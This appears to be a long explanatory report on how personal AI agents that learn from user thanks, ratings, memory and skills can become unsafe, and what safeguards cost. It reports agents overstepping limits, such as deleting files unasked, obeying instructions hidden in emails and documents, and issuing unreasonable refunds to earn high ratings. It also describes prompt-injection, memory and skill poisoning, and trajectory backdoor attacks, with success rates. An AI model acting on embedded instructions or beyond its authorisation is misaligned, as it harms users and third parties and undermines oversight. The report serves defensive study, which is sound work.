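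Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most manual approvals with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly.

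*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) simulates a day of email, travel and purchases, which is closer to the work of a personal agent. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve or reject each action allowed 40.3% of the unnecessary ones. Twelve of the 34 let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet, which nobody had asked it to do.

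Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Thirty of the 34 allowed the agent to call the airport to confirm a flight, and the participants may well have wanted the call. The study therefore measures how often people let an agent go beyond its task, not how often they make a mistake. No real money or files were at stake, and participants finished in about 11 minutes.

The formula for judges' errors multiplies the ratio of flawed to sound examples by *f*/*s*. It gives a rough estimate of how well approvals would filter trajectories. In Yan's study, people allowed 40.3% of the unnecessary actions and 94.1% of the necessary ones, so *f*/*s* is 0.43, and about one in five approved actions would still go beyond the task. Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands. If they approved 97% of harmless ones, *f*/*s* would be 0.89, and keeping only approved actions would hardly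 improve the data.

Yan also had another group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the unnecessary actions the agent asked about. The group without rules approved 40.3%, but the groups are not strictly comparable because people with rules saw only the requests their own rules produced. A rule such as "Ask before deleting a backup" can protect the backup only if the owner reads the request.

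Approvals are even less reliable as evidence of what a user will want next time. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and that permission systems should not treat it as a stable preference. They also recommend distinguishing what an agent is technically allowed to do from what the user intended. Storing "this user allows deletions" after three quick approvals goes against both recommendations.

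People who approve actions with little scrutiny may still watch what the agent does. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. An interruption can redirect a long task, but it is less likely to stop a deletion, which may take a fraction of a second.

The same study covered nearly a million tool calls by other companies' agents, of which only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, an agent that made 100 tool calls a day would make one almost daily. Claude estimated the share from single calls without seeing the whole task. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, so the share could be quite different for an agent that mostly sends email and moves files.

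### When thanks teach an agent to act unasked

The owner never asked the agent to delete the backup. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* that thanking an agent can also lead to unsafe behavior when the user did ask for the action. They trained OpenClaw agents using MetaClaw and OpenClaw-RL, though a different team built OpenClaw-RL.

The experiment had three stages:

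1. **Use.** A simulated user asks the agent to read a file, email or chat post and carry out the task described in it, such as creating a file or adding a colleague to a channel. If the agent does everything, the user thanks it. Otherwise the user points out what is missing.
2. **Learning.** OpenClaw-RL makes 64 updates to an adapter, or MetaClaw has GPT-5.2 write skills after each of 12 conversations.
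3. **Test.** The agent reads new material in which an outsider has placed a similar task. This time the user asks only for a report or summary. A program checks the files and accounts to see whether the agent carried out the outsider's task anyway.

The test measures resistance to indirect prompt injection, in which an agent obeys instructions hidden in outside content as if the user had given them. The outsider who wrote the instructions has no influence on the training but benefits from a habit the agent learned from its own user.

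The researchers used five kinds of task, with 40 new test items for each, and repeated the experiment with the training material in three different orders. The table shows the percentage of outsiders' tasks that the agents carried out, averaged over the five kinds.

| Method and model | Before learning | First order | Second order | Third order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weights (OpenClaw-RL)** | | | | |
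| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.2 | 18.5 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 7.2 | 46.5 | 18.0 | 8.0 |
| Inkling-Small | 3.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 9.5 |
| **Skills (MetaClaw)** | | | | |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.3 | 19.2 | 39.0 | 68.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.7 | 53.5 | 9.0 | 25.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 11.0 | 38.5 | 34.0 | 50.5 |
| Inkling-Small | 2.2 | 16.2 | 16.7 | 39.2 |

The rate rose in all 21 comparisons, but by widely varying amounts. Wang and colleagues emphasize the first order of the training material, in which weight training raised the average by 3.0 to 39.3 points. In the other two orders, weight training raised it by only 0.7 to 10.8 points. Across all three orders, the average rise was about 10 points with weight training and 29 with skills. Order mattered even more for some tasks. After weight training, Qwen3.8-27B sent 77.5% of the messages requested by outsiders in the first order and none in the other two.

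The change in the agents was more specific than a greater willingness to do everything. To identify it, the researchers gave them the training material again, once with a request to carry out the task and once with a request only to report the contents. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B created the file described in an online document 64.7% of the time when the user asked for it and 8.8% of the time when the user asked only for a report. After weight training in the first order, it created the file every time in both cases. It had learned to do what the document said whether or not the user asked, a mistake Wang and colleagues call authorization conflation.

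Measuring only the user's own task could make such an agent look better. In one test, the user wanted a summary of an email sent to a colleague. With its new skills, GPT-OSS-20B delivered the summary in 97.5% of conversations, up from 44.2%. But in 62.5% of conversations, it also followed an instruction in the email to add someone to a channel. A user who received the summary would still have had good reason to thank the agent again.

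With MetaClaw, the habit appears in plain language. GPT-OSS-120B received 17 skills for the task with online documents. Seven told it to carry out instructions it found in files, eight others showed it doing so in their examples, and none required the user's permission. A skill's stated purpose does not always reveal the problem. Qwen3.8-27B received six skills about the format and tone of its replies, but their examples showed the agent creating files. The model then created 45% of the files that outsiders asked for.

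The habit can also spread to actions that were not in the training. Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3.8-27B seven of the skills that told agents to carry out embedded instructions, then tested it on harmful instructions, such as deleting files or inventing calendar events. The model carried out 119 of 162 with the skills and 1 of 162 without them. Because the researchers had chosen these instructions in an initial screening, the result does not measure how often the habit would spread to such actions.

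This version of MetaClaw writes skills after every session, not only after failures, so it could turn deleting the backup into a written instruction for freeing disk space.

### Feedback that shows when not to act

To find out which part of the feedback caused the habit, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B with MetaClaw on several versions of the same file-creation task. They counted how often the model created a file the user had not asked for.

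| Feedback during training | Unrequested files created |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0% |
| Praise for creating a file that the user requested | 35.8% |
| Criticism for creating a file that the user requested | 0.0% |
| Praise for summarizing a text that contained no task | 0.0% |
| Praise for creating requested files, and for summarizing texts that contained no task | 35.0% |
| Praise for creating requested files, and for leaving unrequested tasks alone | 5.8% |

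The last two rows are the most useful to compare because both added 12 conversations in which the user wanted only a summary. Ordinary summaries barely changed the rate. It fell when the texts contained a task and the user praised the agent for not doing it, because the training then included examples in which the same kind of instruction called for different behaviour depending on the request. The agent still created 10 of the 12 files that the user requested during this training.

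Daily use might provide some of this contrast. Business owners receive many emails that contain requests, and when an owner thanks the agent for summarizing one, the owner is also unintentionally praising it for not acting on the request. In the main experiment, the user asked the agent to carry out the task it found in every training conversation. That probably makes the effect larger than it would be with a normal mix of user requests, and the researchers acknowledge that their short series of simulated conversations doesn't represent months of use.

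Another defence needs no further training. The software put markers around everything the agent's tools returned and told the agent not to follow instructions between them unless the user had asked it to. In a separate test of two trained agents, this reduced the share of outsiders' tasks carried out from 95.0% to 37.5% for the agent whose weights were trained, and from 97.5% to 47.5% for the one that learned skills. Both agents still completed all the user's tasks. The same model had carried out none of the outsiders' tasks before it learned from feedback, so the markers removed only part of the harm.

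Agents did better when their skill library included a rule to ask the user before following instructions found in content. Four of the 60 libraries in the main experiment had this rule, and agents using them carried out none of the outsiders' tasks and between 94.4% and 100% of the requested ones. GPT-5.2 wrote all 60 libraries from the same kind of conversations, so the rule seems to have appeared largely by chance. A developer could require it instead.

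### Losing caution without a user

Agents can become less safe even when no user praises them. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term misevolution for harmful change in an agent caused by its own self-improvement. The experiments covered changes to weights, memory, tools and workflows (the sequence of steps in which a system calls its models), and most involved no user feedback.

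In a method called Absolute-Zero, a model invents programming problems and trains on its attempts to solve them. All the models that researchers tested became less safe after this training, and safety declined gradually in two that they followed for 200 training steps. A computer-use agent that trained on tasks chosen to address its earlier failures stopped refusing some harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites.

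An agent can learn unsafe habits even when its training data contains nothing openly harmful. For a personal agent, the likely danger is that practising how to complete tasks weakens its habit of declining or asking. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its original level.

Accumulated memory had a similar effect without any change to the weights. A coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a public set of programming problems three times and wrote down strategies from its attempts. Shao and colleagues then asked it for harmful code. Its refusal rate was 99.4% without the strategies and 54.4% with them. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The agent learned only from programming problems, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of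 users' thanks or corrections. But it shows that notes that help with one kind of work can make an agent less safe in another.

### Shortcuts learned from ratings

One experiment in the same study did involve user feedback. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of rated actions. They then gave the agent a new request for which the highest-rated action was wrong. In one case, a medical agent had received good ratings for calming patients, so it recommended deep breathing to someone who had been shot.

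Leading models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took such harmful shortcuts in more than 60% of cases. Without the histories, none did. Because the researchers wrote the histories to make the shortcut tempting, the figure measures how easily a misleading record can influence a model, not how often ordinary use would produce one.

A longer simulation showed how a misleading record can arise. A customer-service agent based on Qwen2.5-72B served simulated users for 100 rounds and remembered their ratings. Its behaviour remained stable until some point between rounds 50 and 60, when it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings, and its safety collapsed. The simulation tested the agent with only ten requests every ten rounds, so the exact timing of the collapse is uncertain.

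Like deleting the phone backup, issuing the refund immediately benefits the person giving the rating, while the harm appears elsewhere or later. A note about one successful deletion could also influence the next task.

Shao and colleagues tried simple remedies that changed only the agents' instructions. They told agents with memory to use it for reference and decide independently. In the final step of a programming workflow, they told the agent to consider safety when combining answers.

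| What the agent learned from | Measure | Before learning | After learning | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own attempts at programming problems, stored in memory | Refusal of harmful requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Test results, used to revise a programming workflow | Refusal of harmful requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| User ratings in hand-built histories | Harmful shortcuts | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |

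Every remedy helped, but none came close to restoring the original behaviour. For the coding agent's memory, the new instruction recovered 12.5 of the 45 percentage points lost.

All the models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may handle misleading memories better. Wang and colleagues tested newer models, such as Qwen3.8-27B, in 2026, and their results suggest that the general problem persists. But they measured a different kind of failure and used smaller models than the best now available.

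### Whether corrections teach caution too

An agent that learns from users' thanks can also learn from their complaints. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the agent created the file in the first two conversations, received criticism both times, and didn't create it in the remaining ten. Before release, developers also train models to be cautious. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks, and when Claude Code stops by itself, 11% of the time it does so to get approval or confirmation.

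The criticism in that experiment made the agent too cautious, though. The user had asked for the file each time, so the agent stopped doing its job when it avoided the criticized action. A real complaint can be just as easy to misread. Someone who says "not that folder" may be ruling out one deletion or deletions in general, and Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let users say which they mean.

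Corrections also have to be frequent to change a habit through scores alone. If a share *q* of deletions made without asking draws a complaint and scores −1, and the rest score +1, the average score is 1 − 2*q*. In the invented case, asking first averages 0.60, so training would favour asking only if more than 20% of these deletions drew complaints. Only 5% cause a loss, so even if every owner noticed the loss and complained before the next training round, deleting without asking would still average 0.90.

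Corrections in words can do more because one message can contain both the rule and the reason for it. "Never delete a backup without asking me, I've lost two years of photos" could become a lasting note or a check after one complaint. If one refund with a high rating can change an agent's behaviour through memory, one serious complaint probably can too. The objection is therefore much stronger for agents that store corrections as text than for those that learn only from scores. Even so, the agent learns the rule only after the first owner loses a backup, and other owners aren't protected unless the developer shares the note.

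A developer can score permission separately from satisfaction instead of waiting for that loss. An irreversible action would get −1 unless the record contains prior permission, however pleased the user was afterwards. In the invented case, deleting without asking would then average −1, while asking first would still average 0.60. The developer could also add examples that reward the agent for leaving an unrequested action undone, since such examples worked best for teaching the distinction in Wang and colleagues' controls. No experiment has tested this combination on deletions by a personal agent. The results would also depend on what counts as permission, because a rule that accepts every click on "approve" would let through most of the dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers saw.

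## Hostile input and private data in the training record

In the experiments on thanks, outsiders exploited a habit that the agent had learned from its user. Outsiders can also get their own material into the record the agent learns from. Security researchers call this poisoning when someone does it to mislead the agent. The record raises a privacy problem too, because it holds information about people who have never used the agent.

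### How outside material enters the record

In the invoice task, suppliers wrote most of what the agent read. Any of the 34 messages in line 2 could contain a sentence meant for the agent instead of the owner, for example that this supplier's invoices never need approval. If the agent accepted that claim, it might store it as a rule, which would then look like the rules that came from the owner.

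*Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) lists web pages, retrieved documents and tool results as other places where attackers hide instructions. Third-party skills are a more direct route, because the agent treats a skill as guidance from the start. The survey cites a Cisco study in which 26% of about 31,000 public skills had at least one vulnerability, though a vulnerability doesn't prove bad intent.

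Scanning skills before installing them helps less than it might seem. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) describes a study in which three scanners checked 67,453 skills submitted to OpenClaw's marketplace. Of the skills flagged by at least one scanner, more than 80% were flagged by only one, and 0.69% were flagged by all three. The scanners look for different things, such as bundled malware or suspicious instructions, so someone who uses only one will miss much of what the others find. Some of the flags may also be false alarms.

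A false correction can come from a user who is wrong, or from anyone whose messages the agent treats as the user's, such as a colleague in a shared channel. With a shared model, strangers' ratings and corrections also feed into training.

### Why learning makes an error last

Hostile text in a prompt normally stops affecting the agent when the session ends. But if the agent writes the text to memory, the harness can load it again in later sessions, even after the original message is gone. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) warns that one successful write to memory can affect many later decisions.

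A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose hostile text succeeds in one session out of 1,000. Without memory, it affects 0.1% of sessions, however long the owner uses the agent. If each success also leaves a lasting note, the chance that the memory contains at least one such note after *n* sessions is

$$1 - 0.999^{n},$$

which is 39% after 500 sessions. The attacks are no more frequent than before, but their effects accumulate.

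An error trained into the model's weights can outlast both the email and the memory note, because deleting them doesn't change the weights. If the model is shared, the error also reaches people who never received the email.

### A live test of poisoned files

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, measured what happens once false material is in an agent's stored files. They ran OpenClaw on a Mac Mini connected to Gmail, the payment service Stripe (in test mode) and the computer's own files. All the accounts and email recipients were under their control. They divide what the agent stores into three kinds:

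- **Knowledge** is what the agent has learned, such as facts and the owner's preferences.
- **Identity** covers the files that describe the agent's character, its rules and its owner.
- **Capability** means its skills, including scripts that run directly on the computer.

The researchers first planted one kind of false material, then sent a request that could lead to harm, usually in a separate session. The 12 possible harms included emailing out a passport scan and refunding customers without review. In one case, a false note made a particular kind of refund look routine, and the agent later issued refunds without asking. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action without stopping to confirm. They also tested each harm with clean files for comparison.

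| State of the files | Average | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | **24.6%** | 10.0% | 26.7% | 36.7% | 25.0% |
| Poisoned identity | **64.3%** | 33.1% | 85.4% | 75.4% | 63.1% |
| Poisoned capability | **68.3%** | 55.4% | 88.5% | 71.5% | 57.7% |
| Poisoned knowledge | **74.4%** | 44.2% | 89.2% | 83.3% | 80.8% |

Opus 4.6 was the safest model in every row, but poisoning still at least tripled its rate. Planting the material usually succeeded. Depending on the model, the agent accepted 87.5% to 100% of the false additions to its knowledge and 65.4% to 96.2% of those to its identity files.

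A model's caution doesn't help when a skill's script runs without the model inspecting it. Opus 4.6 carried out the harmful instruction 3.3% of the time when it was text in a skill, but 100% of the time when it was hidden in a script.

The researchers planted the material through direct messages to the agent and installed skills, not through emails or web pages. The results therefore show how much damage a poisoned file can do, but not how often a stranger's email would poison one. Half of the knowledge cases used false context from the same conversation instead of a stored note. The researchers tested only files and context, and did not train any weights.

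*AutoRedClaw* (2026) measured how often attacks could lastingly poison the same kinds of file, with 30 cases for each. Attacks on OpenClaw's memory file succeeded in 53.3% to 73.3% of cases, depending on the model. The software around the model seems to matter too. In another configuration, attacks on the file that describes the user never succeeded with GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but succeeded 70% of the time with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

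### Poisoned experience

An attacker can plant a false rule indirectly by leading the agent to write it. Systems that turn past work into skills look for patterns that recur and seem to explain success, so an attacker can supply such a pattern.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *When Experience Becomes Instruction*, tested how misleading records affect SkillClaw, which builds shared skills from the sessions of many users. When they added three misleading records to 27 clean ones, the resulting skill contained the unwanted behaviour in 546 of 600 trials, or 91%. The rate was 61.5% for a second system, which analyses each record separately before combining the lessons. A single misleading record was much less effective, presumably because it looked like an accident rather than a practice worth copying.

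Adding more clean data gave little protection. With three misleading records among 100, the behaviour still entered the skill in 22 of 25 trials. However, the researchers had switched off SkillClaw's optional quality checks, and they measured only what the skill contained, not whether an agent would act on it. *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did test how agents behaved afterwards. Its poisoned tasks led agents to write harmful rules into their own skills. The intended behaviour then appeared in 79.6% of tests on average, while accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by only 1.1 points.

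Material can mislead an agent without being false. In *OEP*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave agents solutions that were correct for an unusual case but wrong for most others, along with warnings about the consequences of doing anything else. The agents turned these into general rules. On OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, accuracy fell from 98.9% to 28.6% in mathematics and from 93.1% to 69.4% on medical questions. On tasks with tools it fell only from 100% to 96.5%, but the agent took more than twice as many steps.

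A filter that checks facts would pass all of these examples, because the error is in applying a lesson too broadly, as when an agent applies one client's preference for PDFs to everybody. An attacker deliberately exploits this mistake, which PAHF and MetaClaw can also make when no attacker is involved.

### When the poison reaches the weights

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) examines how one agent's passing error can affect a model trained on its trajectories. A larger agent collected trajectories in an environment where a tool or web page contained a hidden instruction to leak the user's information. When the larger agent obeyed, its trajectory could become a training example for a smaller one. In the web experiment, other models first rated the trajectories and kept only those with high scores, but poisoned examples still got through.

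| | Customer-service tasks | Web tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned share of the training data | 5% | 2.3% |
| Obeyed the hidden instruction before training | 17% | 41% |
| Obeyed it after training | 100% | 92% |
| Task success before training | 22.6% | 0.6% |
| Task success after training | 43.8% | 16.3% |

A developer who looked only at task success would have seen both updates as improvements, because the smaller agents had become better at their work. The same training run had also made them far more likely to obey the attacker. The experiments on thanks showed that training can weaken an agent's resistance to hidden instructions even without poisoned data, but here the data contained the action the attacker wanted.

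In a related experiment on customer-service tasks, the researchers put poisoned examples directly into a training set of about 4,000. Forty had no effect, 80 produced the harmful action in 1% of tests, and 100 produced it in 97%. A few more poisoned examples can therefore take the effect from almost invisible in one training round to nearly complete in the next.

Further training on rewards for finished tasks raised task success from 35.4% to about 45%, but the model still leaked data in 99.6% of the tests that contained the trigger. The clean training tasks never contained the trigger, so the model was never penalized for responding to it. Even if they had, a reward for finishing the task would not have penalized the leak.

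### One user's votes

Users of a shared model can influence it through ratings alone. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) examines how much one user could change the model for everyone else. The attacker can only send prompts that sometimes lead the model to give a false or unsafe answer, and then vote for that answer. They can't edit the training data or write the model's answers.

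The researchers built a training set of 2,000 examples, including 200 from the attacker, and used a public collection of ratings to stand in for ordinary users. They trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, with a method that learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Then they asked it about an invented animal without using the attacker's prompts.

Training raised the rate at which the model chose the false claim from 5% to either 51% or 65%, depending on the attacker's prompts. Guessing between the two possible answers would give about 50%, so only the prompts that produced 65% clearly made the model favor the false claim. The others removed its preference for the correct answer. In a separate test with fake financial news, the rate of false answers rose from 34% to 80.7%.

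The number of poisoned votes mattered more than their share. With 100 poisoned votes among 10,000 ordinary examples, the model still chose the fake news 73% of the time. So a company can't assume that its other users will outvote an attacker, especially on a subject few others rate.

The results were more reassuring when the model had to answer factual questions in its own words. With up to 5,000 training examples, it went back to its original knowledge. With 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it repeated the false material in 16% of answers. But after only 200 poisoned examples, 60% of its solutions to open-ended programming tasks contained the insecure pattern that the attacker's votes had rewarded.

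Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it has already learned than to teach it a new claim. That would be a risk for personal agents, because a model can already delete things without asking, but nobody tested this. The effect was much smaller under a second training method, which learns from pairs of answers, and the false claim appeared in about 11% of multiple-choice answers. The models had 7 billion parameters, and the researchers did not test a commercial service, which might limit the votes from one account or filter them before training.

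### Private information about other people

The owner of the invoices can agree to let a company learn from the agent's work, but the suppliers have not agreed. Their 34 messages may contain bank details, home addresses, signatures and earlier correspondence with other people. Another mailbox could contain a friend's diagnosis or an employee's complaint.

Training can send this information further than the task requires. In OpenClaw-RL, the system by Wang and colleagues, the user's device sends the interactions to a training server. If someone else runs that server, they receive the suppliers' messages from the owner's laptop as part of the training record, even though the task was only to sort them into folders.

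*Who Remembers What?* (2026) proposes tracing such leaks by planting invented private facts in a user's working files, for example in a half-completed loan application with a neutral file name. The researchers then check whether the agent opens the file, and whether a fact reaches the trajectory, the user's own memory or another user's memory. What counts as private depends partly on the user. Survey respondents disagreed about which categories of information they would share, so a single list of forbidden topics would be too strict for some people and too loose for others.

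Sharing memory between users adds the risk that an agent acts on the wrong person's information. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), the software reserved seven of ten places in the prompt for the current user's own preferences, but an audit of failed tasks still found agents applying other users' preferences.

### What a model may memorise

Standard training covers only the agent's own words and tool calls, so the model learns to produce the contents of a supplier's email only when the agent has repeated them, for example by copying an account number into a payment form or summarising a complaint. Training then makes the model more likely to produce those details as well as the useful action.

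Hindsight distillation can also train private information into a model. If a user's correction reveals that Hale & Co. is about to close, the model may learn to respond as if it had been given that information, even if the news was confidential.

Training a model on the same text repeatedly makes it more likely to memorise that text. CLaaS got its best result by allowing up to 50 updates per attempt. If the same setting were used on a real mailbox, the model would have many more chances to memorise an account number than it would with a single update. The CLaaS and OpenClaw-RL experiments tested rules and writing preferences, so they can't show how often an adapter would repeat private text.

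A developer could measure memorisation by adapting the planted facts from *Who Remembers What?*. The developer would add invented account numbers to the training data, then check whether the trained model assigns them a higher probability than similar numbers it had never seen. A clearly higher probability would show that the model had memorised them. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that it hadn't, because another prompt might still bring them out.

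### Why deletion from weights is harder

Deleting a line from a memory file removes it from the agent's next prompt. Someone still has to find the copies in merged notes, old logs and backups, but a program can search for them because they are text.

A training update doesn't store each trajectory on a separate line that can be deleted. It changes many weights slightly, and each change combines the effects of a whole batch of examples. The reliable way to remove one trajectory is to go back to the weights from before it was used and repeat the later training without it. At Cursor's pace of one round every five hours, a removal request that arrived 30 days later would mean repeating 144 rounds.

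Even that wouldn't recreate the model that would have existed without the trajectory. The later rounds used conversations with models that had already learned from it, and nobody knows what users would have said to a different version. The developer can drop those conversations too and lose a month of data, or keep them and accept some indirect influence from the trajectory.

Further training on clean data is cheaper, but it may not erase what the model has already learned. Boisvert and colleagues trained models they had heavily poisoned on as many as 5,000 clean examples. Afterwards, the customer-service model still carried out the harmful action in more than 90% of tests, and the web model did so in all of them. This shows that new training can leave earlier learning almost intact. It doesn't measure how often memorised private data would survive, because a planted habit isn't the same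 as a private fact. Teaching a model to refuse to repeat an address has a similar weakness, since the model may still contain the address.

### What an opt-out covers

BGR reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train on consumer chats unless the user opts out. This affects more people with an agent than with a chatbot, because an agent's session can include a whole folder of other people's messages. The opt-out applies only to the account holder, so a supplier who has opted out gets no protection when a customer's agent reads the supplier's emails.

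A rule about chats leaves several questions unanswered for a user who connects a mailbox. The most important is whether the company treats tool results as part of the chat or excludes them from training. The user would also want to know how long the company keeps sessions, whether a thumbs-up sends a session to training despite the opt-out, and what happens to a model that has already learned from a session the user later deletes.

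### What the defences cost

Screening the training data for poisoned examples has given poor results. Boisvert and colleagues tried four detection models. The best one for web tasks found 69.3% of the poisoned examples without a false alarm, but it would have missed more than 370, and 225 were enough to have some effect in the direct test. The best one for customer-service tasks found only 20.8% and also flagged half of the harmless examples, because ordinary customer service involves addresses and card numbers. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) hid 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 harmless ones, and most of the filters it tested found none.

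Locking the stored files stops more attacks but also blocks most of the updates the user wants. Wang, Tu and colleagues told the agent to wait for the owner's approval before it changed its knowledge or identity files. The share of false additions that got through fell from 87.0% to 5.0%, but the share of legitimate updates fell from 100% to about 6%. The models couldn't distinguish between the two, so the agent became safer mostly by making few changes of either kind.

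The same researchers also tested a skill that makes the agent check its intent and the reversibility of each action. With Sonnet 4.5, the skill reduced the success rate of attacks through poisoned knowledge from 89.2% to 17.5%, and through poisoned identity files from 85.4% to 9.2%. Attacks through poisoned skills still succeeded 63.8% of the time, because scripts could run without passing through the check. The researchers counted every request for confirmation as a successful defence, so the results don't show how many unnecessary questions the owner would have to answer.

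**Source labels** record who supplied each piece of information. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) shows how useful they can be when several people share an agent's memory. Agents misused another person's login mainly when memory didn't contain the user's own login and described the other person's as if it were the user's. Misuse nearly disappeared when the user's own login was there too. The software has to keep the label through every summary and merge, which takes extra work and storage. Even an accurate label doesn't show whether a claim is true. The misleading lessons in *OEP* came through ordinary user messages, so an accurate label would have marked them as trusted.

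Labels also let a system count people instead of records. Three similar sessions from one account are weaker evidence for a new skill than three from different accounts, and Chen and colleagues explored a rule like this. An attacker can open several accounts, but that takes more effort than using one. Counting people would also reduce the influence of any one user's votes.

**Excluding outside text from training** can mean two things. The first is leaving it out of the words that the model learns to produce. Standard training already does this, but the agent's response to a hostile email stays in the data. The second is removing every action that followed outside text. That would remove such responses, but also nearly the whole invoice task, because the agent reads the mailbox in the task's second line. A developer could instead keep only the actions that a reviewer can trace to the user's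 request, but this brings back the work and errors of reviewing.

**A separate adapter for each user** limits how far poisoned data and private data can spread. It also makes deleting a user's data simpler, although removing the adapter removes the useful lessons too. The agent learns more slowly without other people's tasks, and the company has to store and load an adapter for every customer. The adapter does not protect against a hostile email in the owner's own mailbox, and it may still contain the suppliers' details.

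**Local training** keeps the record on hardware that the user controls. This currently takes more than a laptop. CLaaS used two GPUs for an 8-billion-parameter model, and OpenClaw-RL used eight for a 4-billion-parameter model. The agent also has to run its model locally, or a provider will still receive the user's email whenever the agent reads it. Local training does not prevent poisoning, and it leaves no one able to notice a pattern that appears across many users.

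**Redaction** replaces private details before training. Replacing every company name with the same word would make the correction about Hale & Co. and Northgate meaningless, so the software needs a consistent substitute for each, such as "Supplier A" and "Supplier B". Even an accurate tool will miss something in a long record. If the 34 messages contain ten private details each and the tool finds 98% of them, it misses about seven on average, and the chance that it misses none is 0.98<sup>340</sup>, or about 0.1%. Even without a name, a job title, a small town and an illness can be enough to identify someone. Redacting the record on the owner's device, before it goes to a training server, at least keeps the details the tool finds from the company.

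## Testing, releasing and undoing an update

Some bad examples will get past any filter, so a developer also has to check each update before users depend on it. Xia and colleagues' pseudocode for MetaClaw has no such check. It replaces the agent's weights as soon as training ends and has no step for restoring the old ones. The procedure below adds both, along with the records an outsider would need to audit it.

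| Step | What the developer does | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hold | Keeps new trajectories out of training until delayed harm has had time to surface | The date of each trajectory and of its release for training |
| 2. Label | Marks each consequential action as authorised, unauthorised or unclear | The label and the user's message that supports it |
| 3. Review | Has a person check deletions, payments, messages and permission changes, plus a random sample of everything else | Sample sizes, findings and reviewers |
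| 4. Train | Gives the new version a number | The version it started from and the trajectories it learned from |
| 5. Compare | Tests the new version against the previous one and a fixed reference | Pass marks set in advance, and the result of every attempt |
| 6. Release | Gives the new version to a few users and watches | The share of users, the length of the trial and the conditions for stopping it |
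| 7. Keep a way back | Keeps the old version ready to run | A trial of the switch, and any incidents |

An auditor could then draw a separate random sample of trajectories and rerun the tests. There is a precedent in medicine. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed that makers of medical software that learns set out in advance which changes they expect and how they will check them. Once the agency approved the plan, a maker could release updates without further intervention from the agency.

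### Before training

A long enough hold before training would catch harm like the lost phone backup, which the owner discovered after six weeks, but no fixed period catches everything. If half of the remaining losses came to light each month, a one-month hold would catch 50% of all losses and a three-month hold 87.5%. Longer holds make the data less on-policy, so a reasonable compromise is to hold trajectories with consequential actions for months and release those with only ordinary filing within days. The software also has to keep a list of deleted files so that it can trace a later complaint to the right session.

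The labels should depend on what the user said before the action. A request to "delete the old installers" authorises that deletion. A request for more disk space leaves it unclear whether the agent may delete the phone backup, and an earlier instruction to leave phone files alone would make that deletion unauthorised. Only authorised actions should be used as examples to copy. If a reviewer can't settle an unclear case, the developer can mask that action and still train on the rest of the trajectory.

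A user's thanks can't settle these cases, or even show that the task succeeded. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small customer-service agents every night for 30 days on conversations that seemed to have satisfied simulated customers. The customers couldn't see the database that recorded whether the agent had done the task. The larger agent, with 1.7 billion parameters, had done the task in only 47 of the 232 selected conversations, and its score on a fixed set of test tasks fell from 23% to 4%.

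Checking every consequential action takes a lot of work. Suppose 20,000 trajectories contain 20 tool calls each, and 0.8% of the calls are irreversible, the share Anthropic estimated for other companies' agents. Checking those 3,200 actions at two minutes each would take one reviewer nearly three weeks of full-time work.

For everything else, the developer can review a random sample, but a clean sample proves less than it seems to. Suppose a reviewer reads 300 randomly chosen trajectories and finds no harmful action. The 95% upper limit is the highest rate of harmful trajectories that would still produce such a clean sample 5% of the time:

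$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

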